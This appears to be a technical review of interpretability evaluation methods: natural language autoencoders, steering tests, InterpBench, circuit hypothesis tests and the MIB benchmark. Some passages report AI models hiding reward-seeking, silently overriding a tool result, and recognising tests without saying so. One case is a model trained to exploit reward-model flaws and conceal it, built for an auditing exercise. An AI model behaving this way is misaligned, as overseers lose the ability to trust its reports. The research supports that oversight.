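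Their argument shows that a high FVE can't establish that such claims are true, but it doesn't show that they are usually false. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model may often describe the model's processing correctly. Finding out requires a test that the description could fail. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim about what the activation does, then using the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the tester can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

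### Editing a description and rerunning the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used this procedure on a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA description mentioned a rabbit.

They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, then rebuilt an activation from each version. The difference between the two reconstructions gave the direction of the edit:

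d = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

new activation = h + α × |h| × d/|d|

Here h is the original activation, |h| is its length and α is the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd or incomplete.

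This is a real rerun test, because the model could have ignored the change or produced an unrelated word. But at a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation, so it may have changed the output through an unusual mechanism, as other strong steering vectors can. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have promoted that word directly.

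The method also tolerates some reconstruction error, because any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. A stricter test replaces the original activation with the complete reconstruction from the edited text, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure in Opus could therefore come from choosing the wrong layer, from errors in the reconstruction or from a plan spread over several tokens.

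A second experiment avoided naming the desired output. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took five NLA descriptions of the token at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. All its answers were still numbers.

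Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to that whether or not the original activation contained a belief. A tester could check by deleting every mention of the reward from the description instead of reversing it. If the model then returned to odd numbers, that would be better evidence that it had been relying on the information about the reward.

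The behaviour was also fragile. It depended on the size of the reward and on technical details of how the model ran, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Findings that other evidence supported

The best evidence for NLA descriptions comes from cases where researchers checked them by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue for Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

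In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's output. An attribution graph, built with different methods, supported this account.

These checks could have contradicted the NLA, so they are much stronger evidence than a good reconstruction. But successful cases don't show how often an NLA's suggestions turn out to be wrong, and some suggestions are harder to check. One important use of NLAs is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. The researchers examined 50 tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation as positive if the description of any token mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations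 were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, more than 5% were positive, and in 7 of those 10 sets the models never mentioned a test in writing.

The rate also changed as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested, and it generally fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track some difference between tests and normal use. They argue that this difference need not be a belief about being tested, because an activation that represented artificial wording or a familiar exam format would respond to the same changes.

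NLAs also helped AI agents find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely, in an exercise where the cause had been planted. The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in the systems that score AI responses, then taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is good evidence that NLAs help find hypotheses, but weaker evidence that they read activations accurately. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions may have drawn on information about the documents in its own weights rather than in the activations.

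### When reconstruction improves and explanations don't

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to an auditor's work and tracked the scores during training. Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) described activations from Qwen3-8B. In one group of tests, a judge used the descriptions to infer something about a text's author or origin, such as the author's native language or the period when a book was written. Qwen3-8B could usually answer these questions better from the NLA descriptions than from the text, which suggests that the descriptions revealed information the model had but couldn't easily report.

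All the scores improved in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the NLAs became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method the model used for a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contribute little to reconstruction, so other information gradually replaced them. Stopping training at the highest FVE may therefore produce a less useful NLA.

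Another experiment tested whether an NLA could be used to tell if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer or if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Neither longer training nor changes to the NLA's design helped much. This fits the CHIVE result that NLAs did not help agents predict the effects of prompt edits. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

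After the usual training, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate. Most other scores did not get clearly worse, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement of a Korean language event at Cornell, an ordinary NLA invented details about other universities, while one trained with the reward throughout wrote about an academic event with some "language or cultural participation".

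*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports a similar improvement for Qwen 3.6-27B. A reward for names that appeared in the text reduced false names while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. If true names can replace false ones without harming the reconstruction, then training the verbalizer for reconstruction alone does little to favor the true ones. The reward checked only for exact matches, so it could not be used to check other kinds of claims.

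Neither reward checks claims about the model's own thinking. The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment neither rewarded nor penalized these claims, because it could not compare them with the text. Better accuracy about the text may make these claims more trustworthy too, but a verbalizer could also learn to be careful only with claims the judge can check.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction, but the share of such claims did not rise. Dingeto had more success training the model under study with an added objective that kept chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New NLAs for the small artificial models then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the hidden codes disappeared. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the NLA stated them correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, up from almost never without the extra training.

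A probe trained separately to read these facts was more reliable than the NLA. When an adversary edited descriptions to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still rated a true claim above a false one 95% of the time, compared with 51% without the extra training. The approach gives an independent check on a description's claims, but the developer has to choose the facts in advance and change the model to make them readable.

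## Trying the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

With an ordinary trained network, it is hard to tell when the result of a rerun test is wrong, because the right explanation isn't known. Researchers sometimes judge results against published explanations, but these can be wrong too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an AI agent's explanations of six circuits with those of the original researchers. The original researchers had labelled one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. The language model behind the agent also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published results, so an explanation that matched the published one could have come from memory.

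A network built to follow a chosen mechanism provides a better answer key.

### Compiling or training a known circuit

A tool called Tracr compiles short programs, such as one that reverses a sequence, into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known exactly. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, so a test that works on it may not work on a trained network.

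InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that have a known circuit but more ordinary weights. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Training rewards each network for three things:

1. It gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.
2. When the trainer swaps a variable of the circuit between two inputs, the matching swap in the network has the same effect.
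3. Swapping a component outside the circuit doesn't change the output.

The third goal prevents hidden extra computation. Suppose a network should output 3x + 2, and the component assigned to compute this does so correctly. Two other components might add x and −x, which cancel out. The network would meet the first two goals, but swapping one of the extra components would change its output.

The known circuits still depend on a kind of rerun test, because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks to respond correctly to swapped activations. When they replaced activations with averages instead, only the circuit's components affected the output, but when they used zeros, components outside the circuit did too. This could mean the known circuits are not entirely correct, but Gupta and colleagues note that researchers already consider replacing activations with zeros unreliable. Their training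 also lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant, which zeros would remove and swaps would not.

These networks can show differences between methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes a connection if patching it hardly changes the output, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. The two had seemed about equally good on published circuits, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 InterpBench networks. However, those networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because they were trained until they passed every swap. The small gradients may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage.

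### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random input. A circuit fails if the data show that it beats the model less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
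- **Independence.** Once the tester removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The tester adds random paths to the circuit, which are presumably useless, and measures the effect of removing a connection from them. A circuit fails if removing one of its own connections doesn't have a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

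The tests covered two compiled circuits and four from trained transformers. Of those four, the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year came from GPT-2 small. The other two, for induction and for completing the documentation of Python functions, came from toy models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
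| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one that is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

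The circuits that failed were still much better than chance. The two from GPT-2 were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Both also contained unnecessary parts. Removing about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, or about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, did not change the circuit's faithfulness.

One result suggests that the test itself disrupted the model. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a matched prompt did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations. Replacing all of them gives the model's normal run on the matched prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's mixes two runs. This mixing may explain the extra damage, which did not appear when activations were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not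 enough to judge its quality.

### Choosing the better of two circuits

The compiled circuits show that these tests can accept a true circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues studied whether a test can also detect a worse one. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model. Ten of their tasks used InterpBench networks. The other four used published circuits in trained language models: the three non-induction circuits that Shi and colleagues tested and one for completing acronyms.

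They gave each circuit a faithfulness score, which used KL divergence to measure how close its output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. They also measured its held-out behaviour, which was the share of its answers on 100 new prompts that matched the model's, even when the model was wrong. For the later-year task, held-out behaviour was instead the share of valid answers. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with worse held-out behaviour gets the better faithfulness score.

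To create circuits of varying quality, the researchers took the known or published circuit and swapped anywhere from one component to 75% of its components for others. The table shows how often the score ranked two edited circuits in the wrong order, depending on what replaced the signals outside the circuits.

| Task | Samples from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
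| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| All 14 tasks | 3.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% |

The score also misranked known circuits. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit gave the network's answer 99.9% of the time, while circuits with half of its connections exchanged did so 15.2% of the time on average. Yet with zeros, the score ranked the edited circuit above the known one in 29 of 30 comparisons. Across all the edited circuits for this network, comparisons with the known circuit were wrong 71.7% of the time with zeros, 1.1% with samples and never with averages.

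The researchers then compared circuits that four automated methods had found, pairing only circuits from the same method. The number in brackets is the average loss in held-out behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Networks | Samples from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language models | 18.0% (1.39) | 27.6% (2.28) | 41.2% (5.55) |
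| InterpBench | 8.7% (0.20) | 12.0% (0.74) | 28.9% (2.27) |

For trained models and samples, the rate ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% depending on the method used to find the circuits. Two other faithfulness scores had similar overall rates, 16.4% and 17.6%.

Many of these errors were small. With samples, the median loss in trained models was 0.67 points, which is two answers out of 300 on the indirect-object task, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. A difference of two answers could reverse by chance on another 100 prompts. The two measures can also differ without either being wrong, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer while a larger one may not. Errors were more serious with zeros, where 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

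### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the wrong rankings to context distortion. When a tester replaces the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive different inputs than usual, so they may compute something different even though nobody changed them.

For example, suppose a network answers "yes" if g × x + 0.1 × y is positive and "no" if it is negative. Here x and y are each 1 or −1, y agrees with x on 70% of inputs, and g is always 1. The answer therefore depends only on x. One circuit keeps x and another keeps y:

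| Replacement for everything else | Keep x | Keep y |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from other inputs | Right 100% of the time | Right about 50% of the time |
| Zeros | Always outputs 0, so gives no answer | Right 70% of the time |

Zeros make the wrong circuit look better because they switch off g, which the right circuit needs but which carries no information about the answer.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs whose wrong ranking persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the replaced signals to their values from the model's normal run on the same prompt and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

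This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the search tried up to 50 sets per pair and needed only one to work. The first ten attempts, which restored 80% of the groups, corrected 92 pairs. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of reversing the ranking by luck, at least one of ten would succeed about 92% of the time. The researchers did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses them. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute.

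The changes in the first table are better evidence that the replacement matters, because the circuits and their held-out behaviour stayed the same while the rankings changed. But the researchers always measured held-out behaviour with samples from other prompts, which favours scores based on samples. It also means the "better" circuit is the one that works better in an altered context. The InterpBench networks partly address this problem, since their known circuits matched 97 to 100% of the networks' answers and heavily edited versions usually did much worse.

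### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark for methods that find circuits or variables. It mainly tests these methods on four trained language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, as they perform tasks such as arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions. It also includes a network trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit.

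Because a circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. It then calculates the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger when circuits do the task well, and the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the model's behaviour. If faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, the areas would be 1.2 and 0.2. If it were 0.9, they would be 0.9 and 0.1. The first result would be better on the first measure, where higher is better, and the second would be better on the other, where lower is better.

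The table compares some methods on the known circuit and on the indirect-object task in two trained models. The first column gives the chance that a method ranks a random connection in the known circuit above a random one outside it. The other columns show the distance from the model's behaviour, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
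| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, samples | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching along a path of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples, as the method is slow. The method also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that matter only together. Attribution patching with averages was better than the version with samples at finding the known circuit, but much worse by the rerun score on GPT-2. The benchmark's rerun score uses activations from other prompts, which favours methods that search with the same replacement. A good rerun score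 is therefore not a reliable sign that a method finds the true circuit, although a single network is weak evidence about any method.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, which received ten new methods. One entry averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods. This raised the area under the faithfulness curve for GPT-2's indirect-object task to 2.43, from 1.85 for one of the strongest existing methods. Averaging helps locate components that favour the right answer, but the resulting circuits favour it far more strongly than the full model does. Another entry ignored connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits generally stayed close to the models' behaviour, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama their distance from it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for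 an existing method. No method won on every measure, and no results were reported for the new circuit methods on the known circuit.

Distributed alignment search was the best of the original methods for finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better at this than individual neurons. In the competition, adding a nonlinear step to distributed alignment search raised the method's average accuracy in Llama from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, because a flexible enough alignment can find variables that the network doesn't use.

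### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even a perfect score may not identify a single circuit. Suppose a network has three components that each output 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no" and always agree, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. A tester can keep any two components and replace the third's output with either value without changing that sign. Three different circuits of the same size therefore reproduce every answer, though none contains the whole mechanism.

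Geng and colleagues reported a similar pattern. On seven of the ten InterpBench networks, one method found 25 to 30 different circuits of the same size that on average matched 100% of the network's answers. In one of these networks, the known circuit matched only 97.8%, so ranking circuits by this score would have placed the true mechanism below the alternatives. However, these circuits may share most of their important connections. The researchers had to include every outgoing connection of each component in the known circuit, which in one network raised the number of connections from 30 to 587. The circuits could therefore differ in many connections that hardly matter.

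*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which showed that several algorithms can align with one network, also reports that several circuits in one network can produce the same behaviour. Passing the test therefore supports the claim that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that it is the only such circuit or the one the network uses.

### From small networks to large ones

InterpBench networks are very small, and each carries out a single algorithm, whereas a large language model does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat their networks as an easy case, reasoning that a method that can't find the right circuit there won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

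That inference is reasonable if the failure comes from a weakness that would also matter in larger models, such as failing to find components that work only in combination. It is weaker if the failure comes from how researchers built the network, as may be true of the failure caused by small gradients. The poor result for patching each connection could have either kind of cause, or could come from using too few examples. Success is even weaker evidence about larger models than failure is, because a small network with one task may lack the backup components and overlapping computations that make large models difficult to explain.

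When Geng and colleagues used samples from other prompts, misranking was about twice as common in trained models as in InterpBench networks. Part of that gap comes from pairs with equal held-out behaviour, which can't be misranked but still count towards the total. These ties made up about 38% of InterpBench pairs and 15% of pairs in trained models. Without them, the misranking rate is about 14% in InterpBench networks and 21% in trained models. The remaining difference could come from the tasks or the circuits compared, rather than from how the networks were made.

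Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks that contain many known circuits at once, and aligning variables with parts of an activation rather than with whole components. Researchers could then test methods like distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders against a known answer, in conditions closer to those in a language model.
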